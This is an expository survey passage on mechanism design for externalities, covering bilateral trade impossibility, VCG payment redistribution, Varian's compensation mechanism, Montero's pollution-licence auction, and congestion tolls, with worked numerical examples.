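Suppose the seller's value c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If they trade whenever v exceeds c, a buyer with value v trades with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend to have value v and get the same payoff, plus the difference in value whenever they traded. To prevent this, the mechanism has to let the buyer's expected payoff rise with v at a rate equal to the probability of trade. A buyer with value v must therefore expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider has to provide the other 1/6.

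Clarke payments need exactly this subsidy. The buyer pays c and the seller receives v, so each gains v − c and the centre loses v − c. The expected-externality payments avoid the deficit, but some traders then expect to lose. If the scheme treats the two sides symmetrically, the buyer expects a gain of v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative when v is below about 0.41. A fixed payment from the seller could cover the buyer's loss, but sellers who value the object highly would then lose that much more.

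The result implies that private bargaining may not reach an efficient outcome even when negotiating costs nothing. In the river example, a fixed offer of 0.75 was enough because only the upstream firm had private information. When both sides have private information, any bargaining rules that let them walk away will sometimes prevent a worthwhile trade unless someone subsidises the parties.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how much of the gain a balanced, voluntary mechanism can keep. In the example, the best such mechanism lets the traders exchange the object only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied achieves this. Both traders name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for about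 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. Overall, the traders miss 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable, so they lose only 16% of the total gain.

The theorem assumes that values can vary continuously. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 achieves full efficiency. But Myerson and Satterthwaite note that even a small probability of values in between makes full efficiency impossible. The theorem also assumes quasilinear utility. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can be possible without that assumption, for example if the traders' utility doesn't respond too strongly to their private information. The efficiency loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each trader then has little influence on the price.

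Some centres can compel people to take part. Baliga and Maskin argue that governments must do so for pollution that affects everyone, even if nobody has private information. Suppose, in their model, that three communities each get a benefit of 2√r from a total reduction of r, and that each unit of reduction costs 1. The best total is 9. If the communities share the cost equally, each gains 6 − 3 = 3. If one stays out, the other two cut only 4 units, but the outsider gains 4 and pays nothing. All three have this incentive to stay out, so the agreement collapses. A government that can compel participation can use the expected-externality payments if it knows the probabilities. Other balanced schemes are available where the agents know one another's costs.

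### Returning most of the money

Another approach keeps dominant strategies and efficiency but lets a little money leave the group. The centre first collects the Clarke payments, then gives each agent a refund that, like hᵢ, doesn't depend on the agent's own report. The total refunded never exceeds the total collected.

Cavallo (2006), in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, proposed refunding part of what the centre collects from a group of n agents. To set agent i's refund, the centre holds the others' reports fixed, finds the smallest total it could collect across all possible reports by agent i, and returns 1/n of that total. For a single item, the refund is 1/n of the second-highest value among the other agents. Suppose that four housemates value the use of a shared car on Friday night at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The first gets the car and pays 8. The centre returns 1.25 to each of the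 first two and 2 to each of the others, a total of 6.5, so the group loses only 1.5. In general, the loss for a single item is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest values. Bailey had proposed a similar rule in 1997 that gives the same refunds for a single item but can cause a deficit in other settings.

Cavallo's rule sometimes leaves the agents with less than another efficient scheme would, even when that scheme must also treat everyone alike, avoid deficits and ensure that nobody loses by taking part. Cavallo had argued that this was impossible. Suppose six people value an item at 10, 8, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Cavallo's rule returns 5.33 of the 8 collected. Another rule pays each person a quarter of the second-highest value among the others, minus a sixth of the third-highest, and returns the full 8. If the four highest values are 10, 8, 8 and 8, however, Cavallo's rule returns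 all 8 and the other rule returns only 4.

Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, therefore looked for the refund with the best guarantee. They wrote each refund as a weighted sum of the others' bids, ranked from highest to lowest, and found the weights that minimise the largest possible share of the payments left unreturned. No other deterministic refund rule that is efficient, truthful and free of deficits, and treats everyone alike, has a better guarantee. In a lecture on the work, Guo (2009) gave these figures for a single item:

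| Bidders | Largest share unreturned, Cavallo's rule | Largest share unreturned, best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 13% | 0.085% |

The method also works for several identical units, as long as no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before. Without that condition, the centre cannot guarantee that it will return any money.

Moulin (2009), in *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects*, measured the money lost as a share of the total value the group could achieve. When each of n agents wants one of several identical objects, the best scheme loses at most 4/(3√n) of that value, or about 13% with 100 agents. The loss falls much faster as the group grows unless the number of objects is close to half the number of agents. But with two or more objects, the best scheme can leave some agents worse off than if they had stayed out.

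Balancing the budget is harder for public projects. Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues showed in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* that, with n agents, Clarke payments can take up to (n − 1)/n of the total value. Suppose three residents have 12 to spend on a bridge, and will share the money equally if they don't build it. One values the bridge at just over 12 and the others don't want it. The group builds the bridge, and the first resident pays 8 for depriving each of the others of 4, so about two-thirds of the value leaves the group. Cavallo's rule returns none of this payment, because whatever any two residents report, the third could have made a report that brought the payments to zero.

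For three residents, Naroditskiy and colleagues found a refund that always preserves at least two-thirds of the total value, and proved that no other refund guarantees more. For larger groups, they had only an upper limit on the guarantee, and that limit approaches 100% as the group grows. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) proves that the guarantee itself can approach 100% as the group grows, without restricting how precisely residents can state their values.

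A group can also keep all the money by giving up some efficiency. In 2004, Faltings proposed choosing the outcome that is best for a subset of the agents and giving their payments to the rest. Suppose the four housemates draw lots to exclude one person from the auction for the car, and that person receives the winner's payment. The housemate who values the car at 10 gets it three times out of four, and the one who values it at 8 gets it the rest of the time. The group keeps an average value of 9.5, compared with 8.5 under Cavallo's rule, even though the car doesn't always go to the person who values it most.

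*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) keeps both efficiency and exact balance by using several payment rules and leaving the agents uncertain about which one will apply. Payments sum to zero under each rule. The agents' incentives depend on how they respond to the uncertainty.

### Decisions that repeat

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extended the Clarke payment to a series of decisions made while the agents' values change. In each period, the agents report what they have learned, and each pays for how its presence in that period affects the others' present and future welfare.

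Suppose two people each need a machine for one day. Finishing today is worth 10 to the first and 8 to the second, and each day's delay reduces these values by 10%. The first person should use the machine today, which delays the second by a day and reduces the value to that person by 0.8. The first pays 0.8, rather than the 8 that a one-off auction would charge, because the second will still get to use the machine. The second delays nobody and pays nothing. As long as the others are honest, an agent does best in every period by being honest and staying in the scheme, but the payments generally don't balance.

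Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) balances the budget over time by extending the expected-externality payments. Repeating the 1979 scheme each year can give agents new reasons to lie when values persist. Resident B's report this year can change what everyone expects B's value to be next year, and so change next year's payment to resident A, which B must fund. The 2013 mechanism instead pays each agent for the change that its latest report causes in the others' expected present and future value. If A is honest, this change averages zero whatever B has reported before, so B cannot reduce its contribution by lying. The mechanism still requires independent private information and known probabilities.

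Repetition can also solve the participation problem. Suppose the two residents consider a new project every year, with new values each time, and anyone who leaves the scheme gets no more projects. A −1 resident expects to lose 0.25 this year but to gain an average of 0.75 in every later year. Staying is worthwhile if a payoff next year counts for more than a quarter as much as the same payoff now. A resident who will dislike every project has no such reason to stay. Athey and Segal show that patient agents will stay in a much wider range of settings, provided that their present values don't determine their values far into the future.

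## Charges built from other firms' bids and announcements, 1994 to 2019

Other firms often know more than the regulator about what a polluter's emissions would cost to cut and the damage they do. A rival with similar equipment can estimate the cost of cutting them, and a business downwind knows how much damage the smoke does. In several schemes, the regulator computes each firm's charge from other firms' announcements or bids, so that no firm can lower its own price by lying.

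### An injurer and a victim who know each other's costs

The economist Hal Varian proposed the compensation mechanism in 1994 for cases where the injurer and the victim know each other's costs but the regulator does not. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) describes it as a formal version of the bargaining Coase had in mind.

Suppose a factory would emit 15 tonnes of smoke if left alone, and cutting its emissions to x tonnes costs (15 − x)²/2. The smoke does x² of damage, all to a laundry next door. The combined cost of cuts and damage is lowest at 5 tonnes, where the marginal cost of cutting emissions and the marginal damage are both 10 per tonne.

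In the first stage, the factory names a price a and the laundry simultaneously names a price b. In the second, the factory chooses its emissions, x. It pays the regulator bx plus a penalty of (a − b)², and the regulator pays the laundry ax, so each firm faces the price the other named.

The way to solve the game is to start from the last choice:

1. The factory emits until another tonne would save it less than b, so x = 15 − b.
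2. The price a affects the factory only through the penalty, so the factory names whatever price it expects from the laundry, and a = b.
3. The laundry receives ax and suffers x² of damage. It can choose x by choosing b, and it does best where the last tonne brings in as much as it costs, so a = 2x.

Together these conditions give 2x = 15 − x, so the factory emits the efficient 5 tonnes and both firms name a price of 10.

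No other pair of prices is stable. If the laundry expected the factory to name 12, it would gain from every tonne up to the sixth, so it would name a price of 9 to get 6 tonnes. But if the factory expected that price, it would also name 9 instead of 12.

This argument relies on subgame perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every planned response would still be best when the time came to carry it out. Without that requirement, the game has many other equilibria. For example, both firms could name 12 while the factory planned to emit 3 tonnes whatever the laundry named, and the laundry could not then gain by naming another price. But the plan is not credible, because if the laundry named 9, the factory would do better to emit 6 tonnes.

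In equilibrium, the factory pays 50 and the laundry receives 50, although the damage is only 25. The regulator breaks even without knowing either firm's costs. But the firms can collude by naming different prices. If the laundry names 10 and the factory names 12.5, the laundry receives 62.5 while the factory pays 50 plus a penalty of 6.25, so together they take 6.25 from the regulator. A penalty of 15 for each unit of difference would prevent this, since the factory never emits more than 15 tonnes.

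Firms that do not know each other's costs may still reach the equilibrium if they play many times. The factory can repeat the laundry's last price, and the laundry can raise its price when the last tonne did more harm than the compensation covered and lower it when the tonne did less. This process settles at 10 if the laundry changes its price in small enough steps.

### Paying people to cooperate

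James Andreoni and Varian tested a simpler version in 1999, using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if they cooperated. Before playing, each player offered the other a payment for cooperating. The offers were binding, and there was no regulator or penalty. The table shows the payoffs to players 1 and 2, first without offers and then when player 1 offers 5 and player 2 offers 4:

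| Choices | No offers | Offers of 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 7 | 5 and 8 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0 and 11 | 4 and 7 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 9 and 0 | 4 and 5 |
| Both defect | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

If player 1 cooperates, player 2 gains 4 by defecting, so an offer of 4 for cooperating makes player 2 indifferent and an offer of 5 makes cooperating the better choice. Both offers are less than the externality, since player 2's cooperation is worth 6 to player 1. When a player has only two actions to choose from, a payment can bring about the right one without equaling the whole effect on the other player.

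Theory predicts that everyone will make adequate offers and cooperate. Charness and colleagues report that the offers nearly doubled the cooperation rate, from 26% to 50%, but half the choices were still to defect.

Charness and colleagues then ran nine sessions of 16 people each, using three other prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation rates were 43% to 68% with offers and 11% to 18% without them. These games were harder because even when both players made adequate offers, it was still an equilibrium for both to defect in the final stage. Players cooperated most often when the two offers were equal. They also cooperated more when the offers narrowed the gap between the two players' payoffs from cooperation than when the offers widened it.

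*Does the Varian Mechanism Work?* (Hamaguchi, Mitani and Saijo, 2003) tested the mechanism with emissions trading and found that it did not work as the theory predicts. The size of the penalty strongly affected what people did. In theory, even a tiny penalty is enough to make the injurer match the victim's price, but people who are unsure what the other side will announce, or who do not bother to avoid small losses, may need a larger one.

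### Buying for oneself and reporting on a neighbour

Duggan and Roberts (2002), in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution*, designed a charge for a group of firms whose pollution harms the public. The regulator knows the damage function and can measure each firm's emissions. It arranges the firms in a circle, so that each has one neighbour to report on. Firm i buys qᵢ tonnes of emissions for itself and reports how much its neighbour is buying. If rᵢ is the amount that another firm reports for firm i, then firm i pays

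qᵢ × (the marginal damage of firm i's emissions, calculated with rᵢ in place of qᵢ) + (the error in firm i's report on its neighbour).

The price in this formula depends on everyone's choices except firm i's, so the firm acts as a price-taker even if there are only two firms.

Consider again the two factories that would emit 9 and 15 tonnes if left alone, where cutting emissions by z tonnes costs z²/2 and the damage is half the square of total emissions. The marginal damage equals total emissions, and the best plan is 1 tonne from factory 1 and 7 from factory 2. If the regulator simply charged both factories the actual marginal damage, each would hold back to keep the price down, and they would emit 1.5 and 4.5 tonnes. Under Duggan and Roberts's rule, factory 1's price is r₁ + q₂, and it can change neither number. It buys until

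9 − q₁ = r₁ + q₂,

and factory 2 buys until 15 − q₂ = r₂ + q₁.

Each factory also wants to report accurately, because its report affects only its own penalty and the other factory's price. So in equilibrium, r₁ equals q₁ and r₂ equals q₂. Each factory's marginal cost then equals the true marginal damage, which happens only at 1 and 7 tonnes. Duggan and Roberts prove that, unlike in VCG schemes, this is the only Nash equilibrium whenever total benefits minus damage is concave with a single peak.

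The scheme's weakness is that firms must know one another's costs. They buy and report at the same time, so factory 1 must predict both its own price and how much factory 2 will buy. Unlike in a VCG mechanism, honest reporting is therefore not a dominant strategy. Duggan and Roberts note that the equilibrium outcome changes little if the firms' information is slightly imperfect, but they do not claim that the scheme works for firms that know little about each other.

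The factories pay 8 and 56, which together are twice the total damage. Duggan and Roberts show how to return the money if there are at least three firms. Each firm can receive another firm's payment, calculated so that the recipient's own choices cannot affect the amount. The regulator can also make the scheme voluntary by charging a firm only for emissions above its old level and paying it the same price for each tonne below that level. A firm that carries on as before then pays nothing. In the example, each factory would cut 8 tonnes at a cost of 32 and receive 64, so the regulator would need 128 to fund the payments.

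Collusion is a danger here too. If factory 1 agreed to report that factory 2 was buying nothing, factory 2's price would fall from 8 to 1, saving it 49 on its 7 tonnes. Factory 1's penalty would be only 7. For three or more firms, Duggan and Roberts propose having two firms report on each one and charging a firm extra if the reports about it disagree. With large enough penalties, no two firms can both gain by colluding, although larger groups might.

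### An auction that returns part of the price

Montero's auction, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, is designed for firms that know nothing about each other's costs. Each firm submits a demand schedule listing how many emission licences it would buy at each price. The regulator issues licences until the price equals the marginal damage, then returns part of each firm's payment.

The refund is easiest to work out for a single firm. Let C(l) be the cost of cutting emissions to l tonnes and D(l) the damage from those l tonnes. The firm pays a price of D′(l) for each of l licences and gets back a fraction α(l) of the total. Its bid determines l, so it bids in a way that minimises

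C(l) + [1 − α(l)]D′(l)l.

The regulator wants to minimise C(l) + D(l). The two aims coincide if [1 − α(l)]D′(l)l equals D(l), so the right fraction to return is

α(l) = 1 − D(l)/(D′(l)l).

On a graph, D′(l)l is a rectangle as wide as the number of licences and as high as the price, and D(l) is the area under the marginal damage curve. The firm gets back the part of the rectangle that lies above the curve.

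The factory next to the laundry would pay 10 for each of 5 licences, or 50 in total. With x licences it causes damage of x², so the formula refunds half and the factory pays 25, which equals the damage. Without a refund, the factory would understate its demand and end up with only 3 licences. If it got a full refund, it would ask for all 15.

When there are several firms, the regulator replaces the damage curve with a separate curve for each of them. For factory 1 in the two-factory example, it starts with the number of licences it would issue at a price of p, which is also p, and subtracts the 15 − p licences that factory 2 has bid for. This leaves 2p − 15 for factory 1, as long as the price is above 7.5. The price at which factory 1 can have l licences is therefore

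7.5 + l/2.

Factory 1's own demand is 9 − p, so it gets 1 licence at a price of 8. It gets 0.25 back and so ends up paying 7.75, the area under its line. Factory 2's line is 4.5 + l/2. It gets 7 licences at the same price, for a total of 56, and a refund of 12.25 leaves it paying 43.75. These are the same amounts as under the scheme of Dasgupta and colleagues.

A factory's own bid cannot move its line, so bidding its true demand is a dominant strategy, as in any VCG mechanism. The factory doesn't need to know the damage function, as long as it trusts the regulator to apply the rule.

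### Why the charge does not count the same harm twice

The payment covers both the pollution damage and factory 1's effect on factory 2. This isn't double counting, even though the licence price already reflects the damage. If factory 1 made no bid, factory 2 would buy 7.5 licences. When factory 1 takes 1 licence, factory 2's emissions fall to 7 tonnes and total emissions rise to 8. Half of factory 1's tonne therefore adds to total emissions, and the other half replaces emissions from factory 2.

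The extra half tonne raises the damage from 28.125 to 32, an increase of 3.875. Giving up the other half tonne also raises factory 2's cost of cutting emissions from 28.125 to 32. Factory 1 pays the sum of the two increases, 7.75. The half tonne that factory 1 takes over from factory 2 does not add to the damage, so the regulator charges only for factory 2's added cost on it.

Montero calls the effect on other bidders a pecuniary externality, but factory 1 pays for the real cost of factory 2's extra cleaning. Factory 1's bid also raises the licence price from 7.5 to 8, so factory 2 pays more for the 7 licences it still buys. Factory 1's payment leaves out this extra amount, which is only a transfer to the regulator.

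If the total number of licences is fixed, each licence one firm gets is one another firm goes without, and the charge consists entirely of the other firms' extra cleaning costs. Montero shows that his auction still works and gives the same results as Vickrey's. Dasgupta and colleagues' scheme can fail because the firms can all claim to need no more than an equal share of the emissions and then emit that share without paying.

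### How the payment approaches a Pigouvian tax

Refunds shrink as the number of firms grows. Montero works this out for n identical firms with straight demand curves, when the marginal damage curve is as steep as the firms' combined demand curve. Suppose that together they demand A − p licences at a price of p, and that marginal damage equals total emissions. The price is then A/2. If one firm stayed out, the others would demand only (n − 1)/n times as much, and the price would be

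A(n − 1)/(2n − 1).

One firm's bid therefore accounts for 1/(2n − 1) of the final price. Its line rises steadily from the lower price to the higher one, so the refund is a triangle above the line. This triangle is half as large as the rectangle that the price increase makes on the firm's licences. The fraction returned is therefore

α = 1/(4n − 2).

| Number of firms | Share of the price due to one firm's bid | Share of payment returned |
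|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.25% |

When a firm has almost no effect on the price, its VCG payment is nearly the price times the number of licences it buys. The payment then becomes a Pigouvian tax at the marginal damage. The regulator also learns the efficient rate from the bids.

Each firm's refund depends on its effect on the price, so a large firm can still be due a substantial refund in a market with many small ones. In the two-factory example, factory 2 gets back 22% of its payment and factory 1 only 3%. But if every tonne does the same harm, no bid affects the price, and the refund is zero even for a single firm.

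### Collusion and leftover revenue

Montero shows that collusion need not change total emissions. The most profitable plan for a group of firms is to have one member bid the group's true combined demand while the others bid nothing. In the example, factory 2 could bid for both factories. It would get 8 licences, pay 32 for the damage from those emissions, and pass 1 licence to factory 1. The factories would pay 51.5 if they bid separately, so they would save 19.5. The regulator would lose that revenue, but emissions would be the same and the cuts would still happen where they are cheapest.

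To do this, the firms must be able to transfer licences and money among themselves, and must learn each other's true demand. Montero proposes that they report their demand to the cartel, pay what each would have paid in the auction, and divide the saving in fixed shares. He argues in his draft that honest reporting would then be a dominant strategy, but the two-factory example contradicts this. If the factories split the saving equally and factory 1 claims it would emit 10 tonnes if left alone, rather than the true 9, its total cost falls from 30 to about 28.6. The claim raises the amount factory 2 would have paid in the auction, and so increases the saving they share. A cartel that used this rule could therefore ask for too many licences.

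Like other VCG mechanisms, the auction does not balance the budget. Montero's approximate solution is to work out what the other firms would have paid if firm i had made no bid, and give firm i the average of those payments. These refunds will usually add up to somewhat more or less than the regulator collected. For identical firms with straight demand and marginal damage curves, Montero gives these ranges:

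| Number of firms | Refunds as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% to 150% |
| 10 | 90% to 111% |
| 100 | 99% to 101% |

A regulator that cannot risk a deficit could scale down all the refunds in advance. With ten firms, it would pay about 90% of the calculated amounts. The refunds can look odd when firms differ in size. In the two-factory example, factory 1 would pay 7.75 and receive 28.1, because its refund is what factory 2 would have paid as the only bidder.

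### A laboratory test

Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2019), in *Tell the Truth or Not?*, tested the auction with 623 students in Malaysia. Each student played a firm that would emit 18, 22 or 26 units if left alone. The regulator did not know this number, so it asked each firm to report it and issued licences as if the reports were true. Some groups received licences free, some paid the full price, and some paid the full price and received Montero's refund. The 27 treatments combined these three rules with industries of one, two or three firms and different emission levels. The students played 20 rounds for money and had an on-screen calculator that showed how different reports would affect their profits.

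A firm on its own that would emit 22 units should report 44 if licences are free and 14.7 if it pays the full price. In the last ten rounds, students in this position reported an average of 43.4 with free licences, 14.7 at the full price and 22.1 with the refund. The next table gives the results for all firms over those rounds. Efficiency is the lowest possible total of damage and cleaning costs, divided by the actual total.

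| | Free licences | Full price | Montero's refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, one firm | 93–100% too high | 29–33% too low | Within 1% of the truth |
| Reports, two firms | 162–246% too high | 3–15% too low | Within 3%, except one type of firm at 8% too high |
| Reports, three firms | 221–296% too high | 7–12% too low | Within 2% |
| Efficiency, one firm | 50–54% | 90–91% | 99–100% |
| Efficiency, two firms | 32–39% | 97–98% | 92–99% |
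| Efficiency, three firms | 30–31% | 99% | 98–99% |

The exaggeration under free licences has a parallel outside the laboratory. Before the United States began trading sulphur dioxide permits, the Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters about their costs. Requate and colleagues report that the firms overstated or overestimated these costs, which led the agency to set the emissions limit much too high.

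The refund made reports more accurate, but it improved efficiency only with a single firm, because the other cases left little room for improvement. With two firms, the theory predicts that charging the full price wastes only 1% to 1.5%, because neither firm gains much by understating its emissions. Requate and colleagues conclude that a regulator of two or more firms can ask about costs, charge the full price and skip the refund.

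That conclusion may depend on how little the students could misreport. Each gave a single number, and the regulator already knew the slope of the cost curve. In a real auction, firms would submit full demand schedules. Montero cites theoretical work showing that, with such schedules and no refund, understated bids can keep the price far below the competitive level, even with many bidders. Requate and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their results would hold if firms submitted full schedules.

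The students also did not collude, although they could have earned more under both the full price and the refund by jointly reporting lower emissions. They could not trade licences, so the experiment did not test the kind of cartel Montero describes.

Refunds would matter most in small markets. Requate and colleagues mention Lake Dillon in Colorado, where only four municipal sewage plants hold tradable rights to pollute the water. They also mention a limit Ontario announced in 2001 for six power stations owned by one company. If that company had to buy its permits at the marginal damage, it would have the same reason to understate its needs as the single firms in the experiment.

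## Charges for current impact on roads and networks, 1956 to 2009

The schemes in the last section require firms to submit bids or announcements. A road operator deals with thousands of drivers who submit neither, but it can count cars. *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955), published as a book in 1956, proposed tolls that depend on traffic.

### The toll on a congested road

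Suppose f drivers use a road and each takes ℓ(f) minutes, so together they spend fℓ(f) minutes on it. One more driver increases this total by

ℓ(f) + fℓ′(f).

The first term is the new driver's own journey time, which the driver already considers. The second is the delay to everyone else, so the toll should be

fℓ′(f),

the flow times the slope of travel time. If 2,000 drivers are on a road and one more slows each of them by a tenth of a second, the toll should equal the value of 200 seconds. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, note that the book called this an "efficiency toll". On a network, the toll for a route is the sum of the tolls on its roads.

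Pigou had discussed a choice between two roads in 1920. In the usual modern version, a wide road always takes 1 hour, while a narrow road takes as many hours as its share of the traffic. With no toll, everyone uses the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one, and the journey takes 1 hour. If a share x used the narrow road, the average time would be

x² + (1 − x),

which is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when x is ½. The toll at that point is ½ × 1, or the value of half an hour. A driver on the narrow road then spends half an hour travelling and pays the equivalent of another half-hour, so neither road is the better choice.

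The table measures money in hours of drivers' time:

| Policy | Share on the narrow road | Average travel time | Cost to each driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toll of 0.5, operator keeps the revenue | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Toll of 0.5, drivers split the revenue equally | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Toll of 0.25 on the narrow road, subsidy of 0.25 on the wide road | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

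If the operator keeps the revenue, the drivers gain nothing, because the toll equals the value of the time they save. The last policy applies a result from Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, which shows that tolls on congested streets can pay for subsidies on others. It works only if the number of drivers is fixed, because the subsidies would otherwise attract people who should stay at home.

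To set tolls, the operator needs to know the traffic on each road, how travel time responds to it, and what an hour is worth to drivers. It doesn't need to know where drivers are going or how much they value the trip. Maheshwari and colleagues use the same information about traffic and travel time to revise tolls gradually while drivers learn.

### Drivers who value time differently

Suppose half of the drivers value an hour at $8 and the other half at $20. When traffic divides equally, the narrow road saves half an hour, which is worth $4 to the first group and $10 to the second. Any toll between $4 and $10 therefore puts half of the drivers on each road. If drivers' values were spread evenly between $0 and $20, only a $5 toll would divide them equally. The operator therefore has to know how the value of time varies among drivers.

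The formula fℓ′(f) gives a toll of half an hour, which is worth a different amount of money to each group. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, explain that earlier extensions of the toll therefore charged drivers different amounts for the same road, which requires knowing each driver's type. They proved that charging every driver the same toll on a given road is enough to minimise total travel time if all drivers travel between the same two places and care at least a little about money.

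The proof shows that such tolls exist but not how to find them. But if there are only a few types of driver and the travel-time curves are convex, linear inequalities describe all the tolls that work. An operator can then choose the set that costs drivers least, which is a $4 toll in the example. Cole and colleagues left open whether suitable tolls always exist when drivers have different origins and destinations. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) uses a linear program to test whether tolls can produce a particular traffic pattern among such drivers.

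Even the right tolls can be expensive for drivers if the operator doesn't return the money. In *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (2003), Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden count unreturned tolls as part of drivers' costs. They show that if everyone values time equally and each road's travel time rises linearly with traffic, tolls can reduce these costs no more than closing some of the roads can. Closing a road can help because a shortcut sometimes draws so many drivers onto the same congested roads that everyone's journey takes longer.

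Minimising total travel time treats an hour as equally important whoever loses it. An operator could instead minimise the money value of the time lost. The toll would then be the slope of travel time multiplied by the combined hourly value of everyone on the road. Every driver would pay the same, because the harm a car does to others doesn't depend on how its own driver values time. In the two-road example, the toll would be $10.

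### Charging for the harm done now

The two-road example assumes a fixed number of drivers. If people can stay at home, the efficient amount of traffic also depends on how much they value their trips, which the operator doesn't know. Sandholm's current-impact charge works without this knowledge.

Suppose the narrow road is the only road, and the value of a trip is spread evenly between 0 and 3 hours of time. If a share x of people drive, the trip is worth 3(1 − x) to the least eager of them. The travel time is x and the toll is also x, so traffic settles where

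3(1 − x) = 2x,

at the efficient share of 0.6. With no toll, 0.75 would drive. If trips became twice as valuable, the same rule would lead to the new optimum of 0.75, while a toll fixed at 0.6 would let traffic rise to 0.77. Sandholm suggests that an operator could use the variable toll to find the optimum and then fix the toll at that level. This is simpler, but the fixed toll is right only as long as demand stays the same.

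Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extends the idea beyond roads. Each of many agents chooses an action. Its payoff has a common part, Fᵢ, which depends on how many agents choose each action, and a private part, θᵢ, which reflects its own taste for action i. The centre knows how the common part works but knows nothing about tastes. If xⱼ is the share of agents choosing action j, the charge for action i is

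−(the sum over all actions j of xⱼ × ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ).

This charge is the total loss that a small increase in agents choosing i causes everyone else, divided by the size of the increase. A negative charge is a subsidy. On a single road, where F is minus the travel time ℓ(f), the charge is fℓ′(f).

An agent that chooses action i now receives

θᵢ + Fᵢ + (the sum of xⱼ × ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ).

The last two terms sum to the derivative of the total common payoff, Σⱼ xⱼFⱼ, with respect to xᵢ. The agent's payoff therefore equals the amount its choice adds to total welfare.

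Sandholm's charge makes the game a potential game, meaning that one function of everyone's choices, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its choice. Here, the potential is total welfare. This follows from the central identity at the start of this account, but Sandholm uses it to show what happens before the agents reach equilibrium.

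Under the charge, each time an agent switches to an action that pays it more, welfare rises, so agents can't keep cycling through the same choices. They needn't predict each other or find their best action at once. Sandholm requires only that actions with higher payoffs tend to gain users, and that agents keep adjusting until nobody can gain by switching. Without the charge, behaviour may never settle. For example, when commuters choose departure times, early and late drivers affect each other unequally, so the uncharged game isn't a potential game. Similarly, Cole and colleagues mention that Internet routing systems rarely choose paths by current delay, partly because the choices may not settle.

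### When several outcomes are stable

A process that always raises welfare can stop at a local peak. Sandholm proves that the efficient outcome is the only stable one if the total common payoff is concave, because there are then no lower peaks. On a road, concavity requires each extra car to add at least as much to total travel time as the one before, which is true whenever travel time rises with traffic at a constant or increasing rate. Sandholm finds that concavity also holds in models of computer networks and pollution.

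It usually fails when agents benefit from making the same choice. In the earlier example of three consumers and two technical standards, the total is 23 if all use A and 22 if all use B. Sandholm's subsidies make both outcomes equilibria. To get from B to A, consumer 1 has to switch first, which lowers the total to 19. The second switch lowers it to 17, and the third raises it to 23. Even with the subsidies, the first two consumers would each lose by switching.

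Occasional mistakes can get the consumers out of this trap. In the Sandholm model with a finite number of agents, one agent at a time reconsiders its choice. The odds that it chooses one option over another are e^(g/η), where g is the first option's payoff minus the second's and η measures how error-prone agents are. A theorem by Lawrence Blume implies that, in the long run, the time agents spend in each state is proportional to e^(W/η), where W is total welfare in that state. As η approaches zero, agents spend nearly all their time in the efficient state, wherever they started.

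But rarer mistakes also make the wait longer:

| Error level, η | Time with everyone at A, relative to time with everyone at B | Average number of decisions needed to get from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | About 500 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | About 70,000 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | About 200 billion |

Sandholm acknowledged that the wait can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so the long-run result may have little relevance to a large population. The wait may be shorter if people interact mainly with their neighbours, because a standard that takes hold in one place can spread from there. He left adapting the charges to such cases for future research. His proof also relies on this particular rule for mistakes.

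Both models also require private tastes to be separate from the common payoff. This assumption fails when drivers value time differently, because the same delay costs some more than others. Suppose two identical roads each take as many hours as their share of traffic, and again half the drivers value an hour at $8 and half at $20. If both groups split evenly between the roads, the average cost of travel time is $7. This split is an equilibrium even when each driver pays the money value of the delay they cause others. But the average cost would fall to about $6.78 if 85% of the $20 drivers had one road to themselves and everyone else took the other.

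### Sharing a link by single bids

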